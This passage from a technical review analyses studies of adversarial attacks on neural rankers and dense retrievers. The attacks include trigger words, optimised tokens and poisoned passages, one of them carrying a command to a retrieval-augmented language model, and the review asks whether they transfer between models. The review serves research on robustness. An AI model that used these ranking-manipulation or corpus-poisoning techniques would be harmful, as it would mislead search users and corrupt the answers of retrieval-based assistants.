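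HotFlip, the gradient search in *Order-Disorder*, gained 12 places on MiniLM. A gradient search built on the same idea gained 965.5 places on MiniLM here, also with bottom-ranked passages and a BERT-base surrogate. Its triggers brought 61.5% of passages into the top ten, compared with 47.8% for pasting in the query. The longer triggers and the details of the search may each account for part of the difference between the two searches. HotFlip was already weak on its own surrogates in *Order-Disorder*, so its small gains on the targets are poor evidence that gradient-found triggers don't transfer.

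### Sentences learnt from MiniLM's rankings

*Led to Mislead* trained large language models to write the added text. Its method, CRAFT, collects sentences that raised documents in MiniLM's rankings and trains a model to produce similar ones. CRAFT uses MiniLM's rankings but not its weights. The output is a query-specific sentence of about 20 tokens, considerably longer than the triggers in *Order-Disorder*.

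The paper then tested those sentences on four other rankers. The table compares the stronger of the paper's two CRAFT models with the gradient search from *BERT Rankers are Brittle* on MS MARCO development queries.

| Target | Type | CRAFT, ranks 51–100 into top 10 | CRAFT, bottom five into top 50 | Gradient search, bottom five into top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | cross-encoder | 44.5% | 70.5% | 23.4% |
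| DistilRoBERTa | cross-encoder | 43.1% | 59.9% | 22.1% |
| ELECTRA | cross-encoder | 43.1% | 57.8% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | dense bi-encoder | 27.6% | 31.4% | 5.5% |
| RankZephyr | LLM reranker | 19.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |

CRAFT lost little effectiveness when transferred from MiniLM to the other cross-encoders, at least for documents in the middle of the ranking. It lost much more on the bi-encoder and the LLM reranker, and the short triggers found using gradients lost even more.

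Part of CRAFT's success probably comes from its sentences' overlap with the query. Its training data includes only sentences with at least five key terms from the query and the top-ranked documents, or close equivalents. Adding such a sentence would tend to raise a document's score with almost any ranker. The results are good evidence that query-related sentences transfer between rankers, but they don't establish that short strings of unrelated words do.

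The mean rank changes in this study are hard to compare across targets because the same documents start at different ranks on each. The groups are based on MiniLM's rankings, and DistilRoBERTa ranked many of the same documents lower. Documents in the group at ranks 51 to 100 therefore rose by an average of 113.5 places on DistilRoBERTa, more than is possible from those starting ranks. The shares of documents reaching the top 10 or top 50 are less affected by this problem, but they still depend on the starting ranks.

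The choice of test queries also makes the MS MARCO figures look low. Of 1,000 queries, 875 produced training examples that met the paper's strictest standard, and 800 of these went into training. The 200 test queries were the remaining 75 plus the 125 that failed the standard, so most were queries on which the researchers had already struggled to promote documents. CRAFT brought 56.9% of bottom-ranked documents into MiniLM's top ten on the 2019 TREC queries, but only 22.2% on the MS MARCO test queries. The other cross-encoders showed the same pattern, with TREC rates of 52.6% for DistilRoBERTa and 53.7% for ELECTRA.

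The comparison with PAT may favour CRAFT. PAT gained 79.6 places on MiniLM from the bottom of the list, which is much closer to the 92.9 places that Bigdeli and colleagues measured with the Natural Questions ranker than to the 589.1 they measured with a surrogate of MiniLM. If PAT ran without a good surrogate in *Led to Mislead*, then only CRAFT had learnt from the target's rankings.

### One word from the query

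If much of the transfer comes from query-related words, adding a single such word should have some effect on different rankers. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this on a BERT cross-encoder and monoT5. They averaged the query's word vectors, found the vocabulary word closest to that average, and added it to documents among BM25's top 100 candidates. The added word need not appear in the query.

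The simplest version put the word at the start of the document. On the 2019 TREC queries, this raised 56.6% of documents on the BERT ranker, with a mean gain of 8.2 places, and 57.5% on monoT5, with a mean gain of 9.2. The effects were smaller on the 2020 queries, at 44.2% and 4.2 places on BERT and 50.2% and 5.6 places on monoT5. Neither the word nor its position depended on a ranker, so there was no source ranker and this isn't strictly a transfer test. It works better as a control, much like pasting in the query.

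The paper's headline success rate of 91%, with a mean gain of 13.0 places, comes from a different version, which used the BERT ranker's gradients and scores to choose where to put the word. The same procedure on monoT5, using monoT5's own gradients and scores, raised 65.2% of documents, by 11.8 places on average. Karmakar and colleagues didn't reuse the BERT positions on monoT5, so the 91% isn't evidence of transfer.

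They also found that documents ranked roughly 40 to 80 were the most likely to rise. They suggest that the top documents have little room to improve and that the lowest ones are too far from the query's subject for one word to help.

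## Testing monoT5 against other architectures

In the one-word experiment by Karmakar and colleagues, a word related to the query moved documents about as far on monoT5 as on a BERT ranker. The effects of words from monoT5's prompt vary much more between rankers. Parry and colleagues added such words to passages and measured the change in rank on monoT5, three other neural rankers and BM25.

Parry and colleagues chose these universal triggers by hand, taking the words from monoT5's prompt, so monoT5 is the source ranker only in that sense. An attacker would need to know the prompt and the answer words, but not monoT5's weights.

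### The idea and the design

monoT5 scores a passage by how likely "true" is to follow the label "Relevant:", which suggests two ways to raise the score. A passage containing "relevant: true" might commit the model to a judgement that it then avoids contradicting, and a passage that repeats "true" might make "true" a more likely next word.

Parry and colleagues illustrate this with the query "How long do fleas live?" and a short, unhelpful passage that advertises flea remedies. monoT5 gives the passage a 0.11 probability of being relevant. Putting "Relevant: true" in front raises that to 0.25, and "true true" raises it to 0.46.

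The full test used four groups of strings:

- words from the prompt, such as "relevant:" and "true"
- control strings with the same number of tokens, such as "information:" for "relevant:"
- synonyms of "relevant", such as "pertinent" and "important"
- longer relatives of the word, such as "relevancy" and "irrelevant"

Each string was inserted into a passage one to five times, at the start, at the end or at random places. The passages were BM25's top 1,000 for each 2019 and 2020 TREC query, and only one passage in a list was changed at a time. The rankers tested were monoT5, an ELECTRA cross-encoder, the dense bi-encoder TAS-B, ColBERT and BM25. The paper reports the success rate and mean rank change for each ranker.

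The table shows the mean rank change on the 2019 queries for some of the strings. The monoT5 column is for the base model, the second smallest of the four sizes in the study.

| Added string | monoT5 | ELECTRA | TAS-B | ColBERT | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relevant: | +63.6 | +6.9 | +4.7 | +5.3 | −22.0 |
| relevant: false | +47.4 | +3.2 | +9.6 | +6.8 | −41.1 |
| information: | +57.4 | −2.1 | −1.1 | −10.3 | −2.4 |
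| true | −9.1 | +1.2 | −0.3 | +2.4 | −22.0 |
| significant | +11.3 | +27.1 | +10.8 | +2.0 | −22.0 |
| pertinent | −4.7 | +30.1 | +15.4 | −1.0 | −22.0 |
| important | −5.2 | +25.6 | +4.7 | +1.7 | −22.0 |
| relevancy | +12.9 | +27.6 | −1.4 | +7.1 | −22.0 |

The string "relevant:" transferred weakly to the other neural rankers. It raised 78% of passages on monoT5, 56% on ELECTRA, 50% on TAS-B and 49% on ColBERT. The paper's headline figures, a 78% success rate and a gain of over 63 places, are both for this string on monoT5-base.

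Statistical significance is again little help, because the paper marks even a loss of 0.2 places on ELECTRA as significant. This can happen when a test treats up to 1,000 passages per query as independent.

### "True" fails and "false" does better

The flea example is unrepresentative, at least for monoT5-base. Adding "true" lowered passages by 9.1 places on average, and only 22% of them rose. Adding "false" lowered them by only 0.8 places, and "relevant: false" raised them 16 places more than "relevant: true" did. Even "irrelevant" raised passages by 30.5 places.

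So monoT5 doesn't seem to be copying a relevance judgement from the passage. Parry and colleagues also conclude that their results contradict the idea that the phrase pre-empts the model's judgement. They slightly overstate the results when they write that "relevant: false" beats "relevant: true" in all cases, because on the smallest monoT5 "relevant: false" gained 4.2 places and "relevant: true" gained 5.4.

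The controls suggest a different explanation. "Information:" has no obvious connection with relevance, yet it gained 57.4 places on monoT5-base, only 6.2 fewer than "relevant:". Similarly, "relevant: bar" gained 32.0 places, about the same as "relevant: true".

The same subtraction on the other rankers shows that "relevant:" did better than "information:" by 9.0 places on ELECTRA, 5.8 on TAS-B and 15.6 on ColBERT. By this measure, the word "relevant" itself has no more effect on monoT5 than on rankers that have never had a prompt. The large gain that "relevant:" and "information:" share on monoT5 does not transfer.

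The cause may be their form, since a word followed by a colon looks like one of the labels in monoT5's prompt. Parry and colleagues suspect something similar, because the controls' gains didn't extend beyond T5. The subtraction is rough, though, because it relies on a single control string, and on ColBERT the two strings differed in position and number of copies. On the 2020 queries, the differences were 9.9 places on monoT5, 5.6 on ELECTRA, −0.8 on TAS-B and 11.4 on ColBERT. A better test would add "information" without the colon and several unrelated words with a colon.

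### Synonyms work better on ELECTRA

On ELECTRA, a BERT-style cross-encoder, "pertinent", "significant" and "important" each raised passages by 25 to 30 places on average, and each raised at least 75% of passages. On monoT5-base, "pertinent" and "important" lowered passages on average. These results suggest that the word "relevant" in monoT5's prompt does not fully explain why its synonyms promote passages.

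Keeping only the words that worked on monoT5-base would have discarded two of the strongest triggers for ELECTRA. A word's failure on one ranker is therefore poor evidence that it is harmless on another. This isn't transfer in the usual sense, since the two words produced no gain on monoT5-base to carry over.

The paper attributes the success of the longer words to tokenization, since a tokenizer may split them so that "relevant" becomes a separate token, which a filter that looks for whole words would miss. This could explain "relevantly" and "irrelevant", but not "relevancy", which doesn't contain the string "relevant" and still gained more on ELECTRA (27.6 places) than "relevantly" did (22.5). The words' similarity in meaning to "relevant" seems at least as likely an explanation.

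TAS-B responded to some of the same synonyms as ELECTRA, though less strongly. On TAS-B, "pertinent" raised documents by 15.4 places and "significant" by 10.8. Both models are encoders in the BERT family, so a shared response is plausible, but "relevancy" helped on ELECTRA but not on TAS-B.

ColBERT's rankings changed least. Parry and colleagues attribute this to its best-match scoring, which can ignore an added word. That can't explain why some triggers lowered passages in the ranking. Adding "information:", for example, moved passages down 10.3 places on average, and only 11% of them rose. The added word probably changed the vectors of the words around it.

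Adding "relevancy" moved passages up 7.1 places on average on ColBERT but raised only 35% of them, so large gains for a minority must have outweighed small losses or no change for the rest.

No string improved a document's rank under BM25. Adding one word lowered the document by about 22 places and adding two lowered it by about 41, except that "information" is a stopword, so adding it affected only the tie-break.

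### Different sizes of the same model

The four sizes of monoT5 share a design and a prompt. If similarity of architecture were enough for transfer, a string that worked on one size should work on the rest. These are the mean rank changes on the 2019 queries:

| Added string | Small | Base | Large | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relevant: | +12.8 | +63.6 | +14.8 | −4.3 |
| information: | +111.7 | +57.4 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
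| information: bar | +22.1 | +31.6 | +28.2 | +21.5 |
| information: baz | +11.4 | +31.0 | +8.6 | +62.1 |
| important | −1.7 | −5.2 | +0.8 | +42.3 |

"Information:" is the clearest failure to transfer. It had the largest gain in the study on the small model but lowered passages on the large one. "Important" had almost no effect on the three smaller models but raised 72% of passages on the 3B model. Both patterns recurred on the 2020 queries, where "information:" gained 106.7 places on the small model and lost 0.4 on the large one, while "important" gained 49.9 on the 3B model.

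The largest model, 3B, seems to resist the prompt words, and it penalised all the longer variants of "relevant". However, its biggest gain, 62.1 places, came from "information: baz", a nonsense string included as a control. The "relevant:" row is therefore not enough to show that the model is robust, and a test limited to the prompt words would have missed this gain.

"Information: bar", another control, was the most consistent string across sizes, gaining over 20 places on all four models in both years. But it lost 15.4 places on ELECTRA and 12.3 on ColBERT. Something about it carries over within the T5 family, even though "relevant:" and "information:" alone don't do so reliably.

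A claim that a trigger "works on monoT5" is incomplete without the model's size. Testing a second size takes little work and should come before any claim about a second architecture.

### One word, but not one fixed string

The main limit of the comparison is that each figure comes from the strongest setting for that word on that model. For "relevant:", this was five copies at the start of the passage on monoT5-base, but five copies at the end on ELECTRA, TAS-B and ColBERT. The row therefore doesn't show that any single edit works on every model.

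The results still put a limit on how well a fixed string could transfer. Write $g_m(w,s)$ for the mean rank change on model $m$ when word $w$ is added in setting $s$, where a setting is a position and a number of copies. The paper gives $\max_s g_m(w,s)$ for each model. A transfer test would take the source's best setting, $s^*$, and measure it on the target, where

$$g_{\text{target}}(w,s^*) \le \max_s\, g_{\text{target}}(w,s)$$

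The published gain on a target is thus a ceiling. Five copies of "relevant:" at the start can gain at most about 6.9 places on ELECTRA, which makes the transfer ratio at most 11%. The corresponding ceilings are 7% for TAS-B and 8% for ColBERT. (They are approximate because each word has a single setting for both years, which may not be the best one for 2019 alone.)

Because each result is the best of 15 settings, the failures are more convincing than the successes. If "information:" lost places on ELECTRA even in its best setting, the version that worked on monoT5 should have done no better there. The small gains may come partly from picking the best setting. "Relevant:" gained 5.3 places on ColBERT and 4.7 on TAS-B in 2019, but only 1.6 and 1.3 in 2020.

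The choice of settings makes BM25's losses look smaller. The BM25 figure for "relevant:" is for a single copy, the least harmful option. The version that works on monoT5 has five copies, which would lengthen the passage further and lower its rank more. Estimating whether a passage with a monoT5 trigger would get through a BM25 first stage requires measuring the five-copy version.

Parry and colleagues released their code, so a tester could rerun the comparison with fixed strings. It would be useful to report all 15 settings for every model and mark the monoT5 setting.

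### Where each architecture is sensitive

Fourteen strings raised passages on monoT5-base in 2019, and 13 of them worked best at the start of the passage. The large gains on ELECTRA and TAS-B came mostly from five copies at the end. On monoT5, the gains from the strongest strings also tended to grow with the number of copies. Parry and colleagues compare this to a word-matching formula, except that the repeated words are unrelated to the query.

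They suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which language model the target uses may do better to add words at the end. That would be risky if the target might be monoT5, since they also found that monoT5 generally penalised words at the end. The advice makes sense only if the target is probably a BERT-type ranker.

Even BERT-type rankers may not all favor triggers at the end. Wang and colleagues' BERT ranker was most sensitive to the start of full web pages, and the full triggers in *Order-Disorder* worked about equally well at the start and the end on MiniLM. A test on a new ranker should measure both positions separately instead of inferring the better one from the architecture.

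Most of the control strings lowered passages in ELECTRA's ranking, including "bar", which lowered them by 7.2 places even at its best setting. Added length alone therefore doesn't explain why the end position works better on ELECTRA.

### The effect on the top ten

Mean rank change is a poor measure of a search system's robustness, which Liu and colleagues define in their 2024 survey as the stability of its top results.

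Parry and colleagues measured the top ten with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant passages come first. In their worst case, they added to every non-relevant passage whichever string raised it most. On the 2019 queries, monoT5 fell from 0.70 to 0.67, ELECTRA from 0.71 to 0.69, TAS-B from 0.69 to 0.67 and ColBERT from 0.68 to 0.66. The ColBERT drop was not statistically significant, and BM25 stayed at 0.48.

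The rankers look much more alike here than in the table of mean rank changes. In 2020, ColBERT lost more (0.66 to 0.62) than ELECTRA (0.70 to 0.67), although few strings had changed its ranks much on average. This is partly because the best string varies by passage and by model, so ELECTRA's figure includes the synonyms that work well on it. The scenario is also extreme, because many edited passages compete at once and the best string is known for each.

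The paper also reports that the attacks change which ranker looks better. Its example doesn't support this, because monoT5 leads TAS-B both without any attack (0.70 to 0.69) and when only relevant passages receive strings (0.73 to 0.72).

### Summaries written by language models

The study also tested text that is harder to spot than repeated labels. Parry and colleagues used two language models, Alpaca and ChatGPT, to summarize each passage in one sentence that included words such as "relevant" or "true", then put that sentence before the passage. In a second version, they used the models to paraphrase the whole passage and include such words. Neither method used the query. The summaries aren't universal triggers because they differ between passages.

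| Added or rewritten text | monoT5-base | ELECTRA | TAS-B | ColBERT | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by Alpaca | +2.9 | +4.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +3.9 |
| Summary by ChatGPT | +1.9 | +3.0 | +0.1 | −2.0 | +3.0 |
| Paraphrase by Alpaca | +2.4 | +4.1 | +0.4 | +1.3 | −14.9 |
| Paraphrase by ChatGPT | +3.0 | +2.6 | +1.3 | +1.3 | −27.1 |

In the study, only the summaries raised passages on BM25 as well as on both cross-encoders. Their effect also varied much less across monoT5 sizes than that of the single words. Alpaca's summaries raised passages by 2.2 to 3.3 places on all four sizes in 2019.

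The reason is probably word matching. A summary repeats the main terms of its passage, and some of those terms are likely to be in the query. The paper doesn't test summaries without the added words, so its results can't show whether "relevant" and "true" contributed anything. Adding that control would be simple, and it might show that the attack works only because of the summary.

These gains are far smaller than the 63.6 places for "relevant:", but the comparison may be unfair. A caption in the paper suggests that the language models rewrote only the top 100 passages, which had less room to rise. The 2019 figures could also be slightly high, because Parry and colleagues used passages from the same data to choose their instructions to the language models. On the 2020 queries, ChatGPT's summaries gained only 0.6 places on monoT5-base and raised fewer than half of the passages.

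### Newer prompted rerankers

Later work has tested more types of model, but with different kinds of inserted text. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) covers embedding models, rerankers and language models that judge relevance. It inserts queries, keywords and sentences at the start, middle or end of passages, again using the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries. Inserting a query tests vulnerability to keyword stuffing, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to a ranker's own prompt.

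In *Led to Mislead*, the CRAFT sentences raised 88.7% of the mid-ranked documents on an LLM reranker, by 37.9 places on average. Because those sentences were query-specific and full of related terms, the result neither confirms nor contradicts what Parry and colleagues found for "relevant:" and "information:".

Repeating the experiment on a newer prompted reranker would involve two separate tests. Adding monoT5's strings unchanged would measure transfer. Building new strings from the newer model's own labels would measure whether it has the same weakness, but a gain there wouldn't mean that anything had transferred from monoT5.

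## Testing dense bi-encoders

A dense bi-encoder encodes documents before it receives a query, so a trigger can only work by moving the document's vector. A query-specific trigger must move it closer to one query's vector, and a universal trigger must move it closer to those of many queries.

Most of the evidence comes from work on corpus poisoning, a related problem in which an attacker adds whole new passages to the collection. This gives the attacker more freedom than adding a phrase to an existing document, so a failure to transfer is stronger evidence about trigger phrases than a success.

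### One vector, many queries

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, searched for text with the highest possible average score over a set of training queries. For a string $x$ added to a document $d$, the same objective is

$$\arg\max_x \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(d\odot x) \;=\; \arg\max_x \;\bar q\cdot E_P(d\odot x)$$

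where $\bar q$ is the mean of the query vectors. The two sides are equal because the dot product is linear. So the search depends only on the mean, and two quite different sets of queries with the same mean vector would give the same trigger.

Some retrievers use the cosine instead, which divides out the lengths of the vectors. The average then becomes

$$\bar u\cdot\frac{E_P(d\odot x)}{\lVert E_P(d\odot x)\rVert} \;\le\; \lVert\bar u\rVert$$

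where $\bar u$ is the mean of the queries' unit vectors. If the queries point in very different directions, $\bar u$ is short and no string can be close to all of them. The dot product has no such ceiling, since a trigger can also gain by making the document's vector longer.

To handle varied queries, Zhong and colleagues grouped similar ones and made one passage for each group. Each passage had 50 tokens, all of which they could change. The table shows the share of held-out Natural Questions queries for which at least one added passage reached the top 20 of 2.6 million passages.

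| Retriever attacked | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| ColBERT | 0.1% | 3.0% | 11.5% |

Contriever is a bi-encoder trained without labelled questions, and Contriever-MS is the same model further trained on MS MARCO. DPR, by Karpukhin and colleagues, and ANCE are bi-encoders trained on labelled pairs. ColBERT, a late-interaction model, was the hardest to attack, though 250-token passages raised its last figure to 20.1%.

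A single passage worked for most queries only on Contriever. On the other bi-encoders, it nearly always failed even with full access to the weights, so there was no universal effect to transfer.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports much higher success rates on ANCE than the 1.0% above. With one passage, its attack reached 80.92% on one dataset and 65.68% on another. Its improved search beat HotFlip by 15.24 points on the first dataset, so HotFlip reached 65.68% there. This is exactly the figure given for the second dataset, so one of the numbers may have been miscopied. The difference between 1% and 66% for much the same method probably comes from the experimental setup, and a success rate for a single passage is hard to interpret without knowing the collection and the cutoff.

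### The document gets in the way

A trigger phrase also has to outweigh the text it is attached to. Zhong and colleagues came close to testing this when they fixed a sentence of misinformation at the start of each passage and let the search change only the rest. On Contriever, the success rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) similarly appends an optimised trigger to a chosen text. In one example, the text is a negative sentence about the iPhone, aimed at iPhone queries. The attack needs the retriever's weights, so using it on a model whose weights are hidden would depend on the trigger transferring from another model.

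The length of the added string matters too. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, attacked systems that retrieve passages and hand them to a language model to write an answer. They wanted their passage retrieved only when the user's query contained a chosen keyword, such as "xbox". (They call this keyword the trigger. Here, a trigger is still the string added to the document.) Their search therefore raised the passage's similarity to queries with the keyword and lowered it for the same queries without it:

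$$\min_x \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\text{sim}(p_x, q_i) - \text{sim}(p_x, q_i\oplus k)\Big]$$

Here $p_x$ is the passage with the optimised string $x$, and $q_i\oplus k$ is a query with the keyword appended. The string should work for any question that mentions the Xbox, so it is universal within a narrow group of queries.

The passage reached Contriever's top five for only 17.7% of such queries with 32 optimised tokens, 44% with 64, and 96% with 128. The rest of the passage was a short command to the language model. A five-word trigger on a normal document would be much weaker, although it might still raise the document's rank without bringing it into the top five.

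### Why the effect may not carry over

It is tempting to say that a trigger fails to transfer because each model has its own vector space. This is true but incomplete. Suppose someone rotates all the query and passage vectors of a bi-encoder by the same rotation $R$. The scores don't change:

$$\big(R\,E_Q(q)\big)\cdot\big(R\,E_P(p)\big) = E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(p)$$

The axes of a vector space are therefore arbitrary, so a tester who finds a direction in one model can't simply look up its counterpart in another. The two models' vectors may not even have the same number of dimensions. But the rotated model would rank every document exactly as the original does, including the one with the trigger, so different axes alone can't prevent transfer.

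For a trigger to transfer, its words must have a similar effect on both retrievers. Training makes both place ordinary questions near ordinary answers, but it does little to make them place a string of unrelated word fragments near the same questions. Natural text about the query's subject should therefore transfer better than optimised gibberish, as it seemed to on cross-encoders.

### From one retriever to another

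Zhong and colleagues found almost no transfer. Passages made for one retriever succeeded on less than 0.5% of queries when tested on a similar retriever (for example, from Contriever to Contriever-MS) and on none when tested on a different model family. Contriever and Contriever-MS have the same architecture and starting weights, so further training was enough to remove nearly all of the effect. BM25 didn't retrieve the Contriever passages for any query. Later reproductions on a wider range of dense retrievers also found that the attack did poorly without access to the target retriever.

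Chaudhari and colleagues found somewhat more transfer between the two Contriever models. The table compares direct attacks on each retriever with the passage made for Contriever. The figures for the direct attacks are averages over three keywords.

| Target | Top five, passage made for this retriever | Top five, passage made for Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94% | n/a |
| Contriever-MS | 68% | 16% |
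| DPR | 57% | 0% |
| ANCE | not reported | 0% |

The direct attacks show that Contriever-MS and DPR are vulnerable to this kind of passage, but not to the one made for Contriever. The 16% is a rough figure because the paper doesn't say which keyword it comes from, and success rates vary a lot by keyword. On Contriever-MS, direct attacks succeeded for 93% of queries about LeBron James but only 52% of those about the Xbox.

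Phantom's passages only had to match queries containing a particular keyword, whereas Zhong and colleagues wanted theirs to match queries on any subject. Some of the commands in Phantom's passages also contained the keyword. Either difference might explain why 16% is so much higher than 0.5%.

Passages made of the repeated keyword and the command never reached Contriever's top five. Chaudhari and colleagues take this as evidence that good retrievers respond more to overall meaning than to single words. They may be right, but MS MARCO has over eight million passages, and many real ones about the Xbox would compete for those five places. Repeating the keyword could have moved a passage up by a million ranks and still counted as a failure.

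The near-zero transfer results have the same problem. If a passage rises from rank 3,000,000 to rank 400 on DPR, it has transferred in the sense that it gained rank, but a top-five or top-20 measure won't count it. The results are strong evidence that these passages don't reach the first page on another retriever, but weaker evidence that they have no effect there.

Exact ranks would settle this, and they are cheap to compute on a bi-encoder because the other passages' vectors don't change. A tester encodes the edited document once and counts the stored passages that score higher:

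$$r'(q) = 1 + \big|\{p : E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(p) > E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(d\odot x)\}\big|$$

The count should leave out the original document. If the system splits documents into chunks before encoding them, the trigger changes only the chunk that contains it, so the tester should record the rank of the document's highest-ranked chunk.

In one case, trigger passages appear to have worked on an undisclosed retriever, the one in ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that answers questions from a user's own files. Chaudhari and colleagues added passages made on Contriever, and ChatRTX retrieved them in both demonstrations, one with "Xbox" in a set of gaming articles and one with "credit" in a collection of company emails. These collections are far smaller than MS MARCO, and the retriever might resemble Contriever. The Xbox passage also contained the keyword in plain text. Without a control passage that contains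 the keyword but no optimised string, we cannot tell whether the optimisation contributed anything.

### Other datasets are much easier

Passages transfer far better to new datasets than to new models. Chaudhari and colleagues made a passage with MS MARCO queries and tested it on Natural Questions with the same retriever, where it reached the top five every time. Zhong and colleagues made 50 passages for Contriever with Natural Questions and added them to eight other collections. The success rate was 94.1% on financial questions and 90.0% on COVID-19 questions, and the lowest was 69.6%, on a collection of arguments. They concluded that similarity between training and test queries did not by itself explain these results.

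One possible explanation is that Contriever places most queries in roughly the same region, whatever their subject, so passages aimed at that region work on any dataset. This would also explain why a single passage was enough for 84.2% of queries on Contriever. Comparing the mean query vectors of several datasets would be an easy way to check.

Papers sometimes call both kinds of result transfer. A claim that a trigger "transfers to unseen domains" usually refers to new queries or documents on the source ranker, not to a different model.

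### Imitating the retriever

Using a surrogate changes the results for bi-encoders, as it did for cross-encoders. In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked the retriever coCondenser, which returned only its top ten documents for each query. They submitted each of those ten as a new query, which gave up to 100 documents. They then trained a BERT-base bi-encoder as the surrogate, teaching it to score the first ten above the others and above results for unrelated queries. They needed no relevance labels or scores from the target.

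The attack is query-specific and adds far more than a phrase. It collects documents that the target returns for the query, picks a few that represent different topics, and appends one to the document being promoted. It then replaces words with synonyms, using the surrogate's gradients to choose them. The white-box version uses the target's own gradients.

| Collection | Measure | Surrogate | White-box |
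|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO documents | reached top 10 | 35.2% | 38.8% |
| MS MARCO documents | reached top 100 | 74.3% | 77.1% |
| MS MARCO passages | reached top 100 | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| MS MARCO passages | reached top 1,000 | 65.3% | 68.1% |

The attack scored less than four points lower with the surrogate on every measure. But these figures don't isolate the benefit of imitation, because the appended document came from the target's own results and would be relevant without a surrogate. Appending it alone brought 15.8% of documents into the top ten, changing words alone brought in 29.8%, and the full attack brought in 36.1%. The surrogate's gradients therefore seem to matter. Testing gradients from an ordinary public bi-encoder such as Contriever would show whether the surrogate has to imitate the target, but the study doesn't include that control.

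The paper's numbers also have two inconsistencies. The same setting has a rate of 36.1% in the main results and 35.2% in the white-box comparison, a small difference that may come from separate runs. The larger inconsistency is in the mixed test set, which should be a random sample of easy, middle and hard documents. The attack reached 55.4%, 51.9% and 34.9% on those three groups, so an equal mixture would give about 47%, not 36%. An uneven sample can't explain the gap, because the strongest competing method scored 32.0% on the mixed set, exactly the average of its results on the three groups. The comparison between surrogate and white-box is still useful if both used the same documents, but the absolute rates need caution.

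Wei and colleagues adapted PAT, the trigger method from *Order-Disorder*, to bi-encoders. It did badly, bringing 12.7% of the mixed documents into the top ten, while replacing some of the document's words with query terms brought in 23.0%. They used PAT to search for new triggers, so the result doesn't show how its original triggers would do on a bi-encoder.

### One string against seven embedding models

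The broadest test of transfer between embedding models concerns hiding documents. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model, Qwen1.5-4B, as the surrogate and added ten tokens to the end of each document. The attack used no real queries and no output from the target models. A language model wrote likely queries for each document, and the search then alternated between changing the added tokens to move the document away from these queries and changing the queries to move them closer to it again. Each string is made for one document but should work for any query, so it is neither universal nor query-specific in the usual sense.

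Li and colleagues tested the strings on four subject collections from BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult retrieval questions. The table gives recall at 50, the share of relevant documents that reached the top 50, averaged over the four collections. The last column gives results for PoisonedRAG, a comparison method in which a language model received the real query and wrote tokens meant to lower the document's rank.

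| Target | Original | Li and colleagues' tokens | PoisonedRAG tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 0.442 | 0.375 | 0.494 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.428 | 0.405 | 0.462 |
| E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Embedding-Gemma-300M | 0.419 | 0.399 | 0.459 |
| Jina-Embeddings-v3 | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.457 |
| Granite-Embedding-r2 | 0.334 | 0.323 | 0.356 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.333 | 0.329 | 0.362 |

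Recall dropped most, by about 15%, on the model from the surrogate's own family, and by 1% to 11% on the others. The comparison methods don't include random tokens, which would probably also lower recall a little, so the search may have contributed little to the smaller drops.

The family advantage seems to come from the word embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any further processing. The attack compares documents and queries using only these vectors. When Li and colleagues used the surrogate's final vectors instead, recall on Qwen1.5-7B was about 0.434, almost the same as without an attack. The switch made much less difference on Jina and Gemma. Li and colleagues attribute most of the attack's effect to the alternating search, but on Qwen1.5-7B nearly all of the effect depended on the word embeddings.

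PoisonedRAG's tokens were supposed to hide the documents, but they raised recall on all seven models. This failure is more relevant to promotion than the attack's success. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model wrote words related to the query even when told to do the opposite. If so, this was accidental keyword stuffing, and it transferred more evenly than the optimised tokens. They also suspect that Qwen3-Embedding's developers trained it to resist injected text, but that explanation is less convincing because the related words still raised its recall from 0.333 to 0.362.

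### The transfer theorem

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect transfer. It starts from the observation that embedding models place texts on the same topic close together. They call a retriever $f$ precise for a topic $T$, with margin $\varepsilon$ and share $p$, if at least a share $p$ of the texts $z$ outside the topic satisfy

$$\text{sim}(f(a),f(b)) \;\ge\; \text{sim}(f(c),f(z)) + \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } a,b,c\in T$$

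In words, any two texts on the topic are more similar to each other than any text on the topic is to $z$. The test of this condition used 240 documents that a language model wrote on 24 topics. On Qwen1.5-7B with no margin, the condition held in 87% of cases for comedy films and 100% for Gothic architecture. With a margin of 0.3, it held in 0% of cases for comedy films and 87% for Gothic architecture.

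The theorem concerns a surrogate $g$ and a target $f$. Suppose that on $g$, the edited document $d'$ is less similar to every text on its topic than any two of those texts are to each other. The theorem then treats $d'$ as a text outside the topic. Since $f$ separates most outside texts from the topic, it should separate $d'$ too, with probability $p$:

$$\text{sim}(f(d'),f(q)) \;\le\; \min_{a,b\in T}\text{sim}(f(a),f(b)) - \varepsilon$$

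(The printed theorem has the surrogate's similarities on the right, and its proof has the maximum where the definition gives the minimum. The version above is the one that follows from the definition.)

The weak step is treating $d'$ as outside the topic. A biology article with ten stray tokens at the end is still about biology, and the surrogate's vector for it has moved because the attack worked on that model. The theorem was meant to establish whether the attack also works on the target. A second problem is that the probability $p$ describes ordinary texts on other subjects, and an optimised document isn't a random draw from those.

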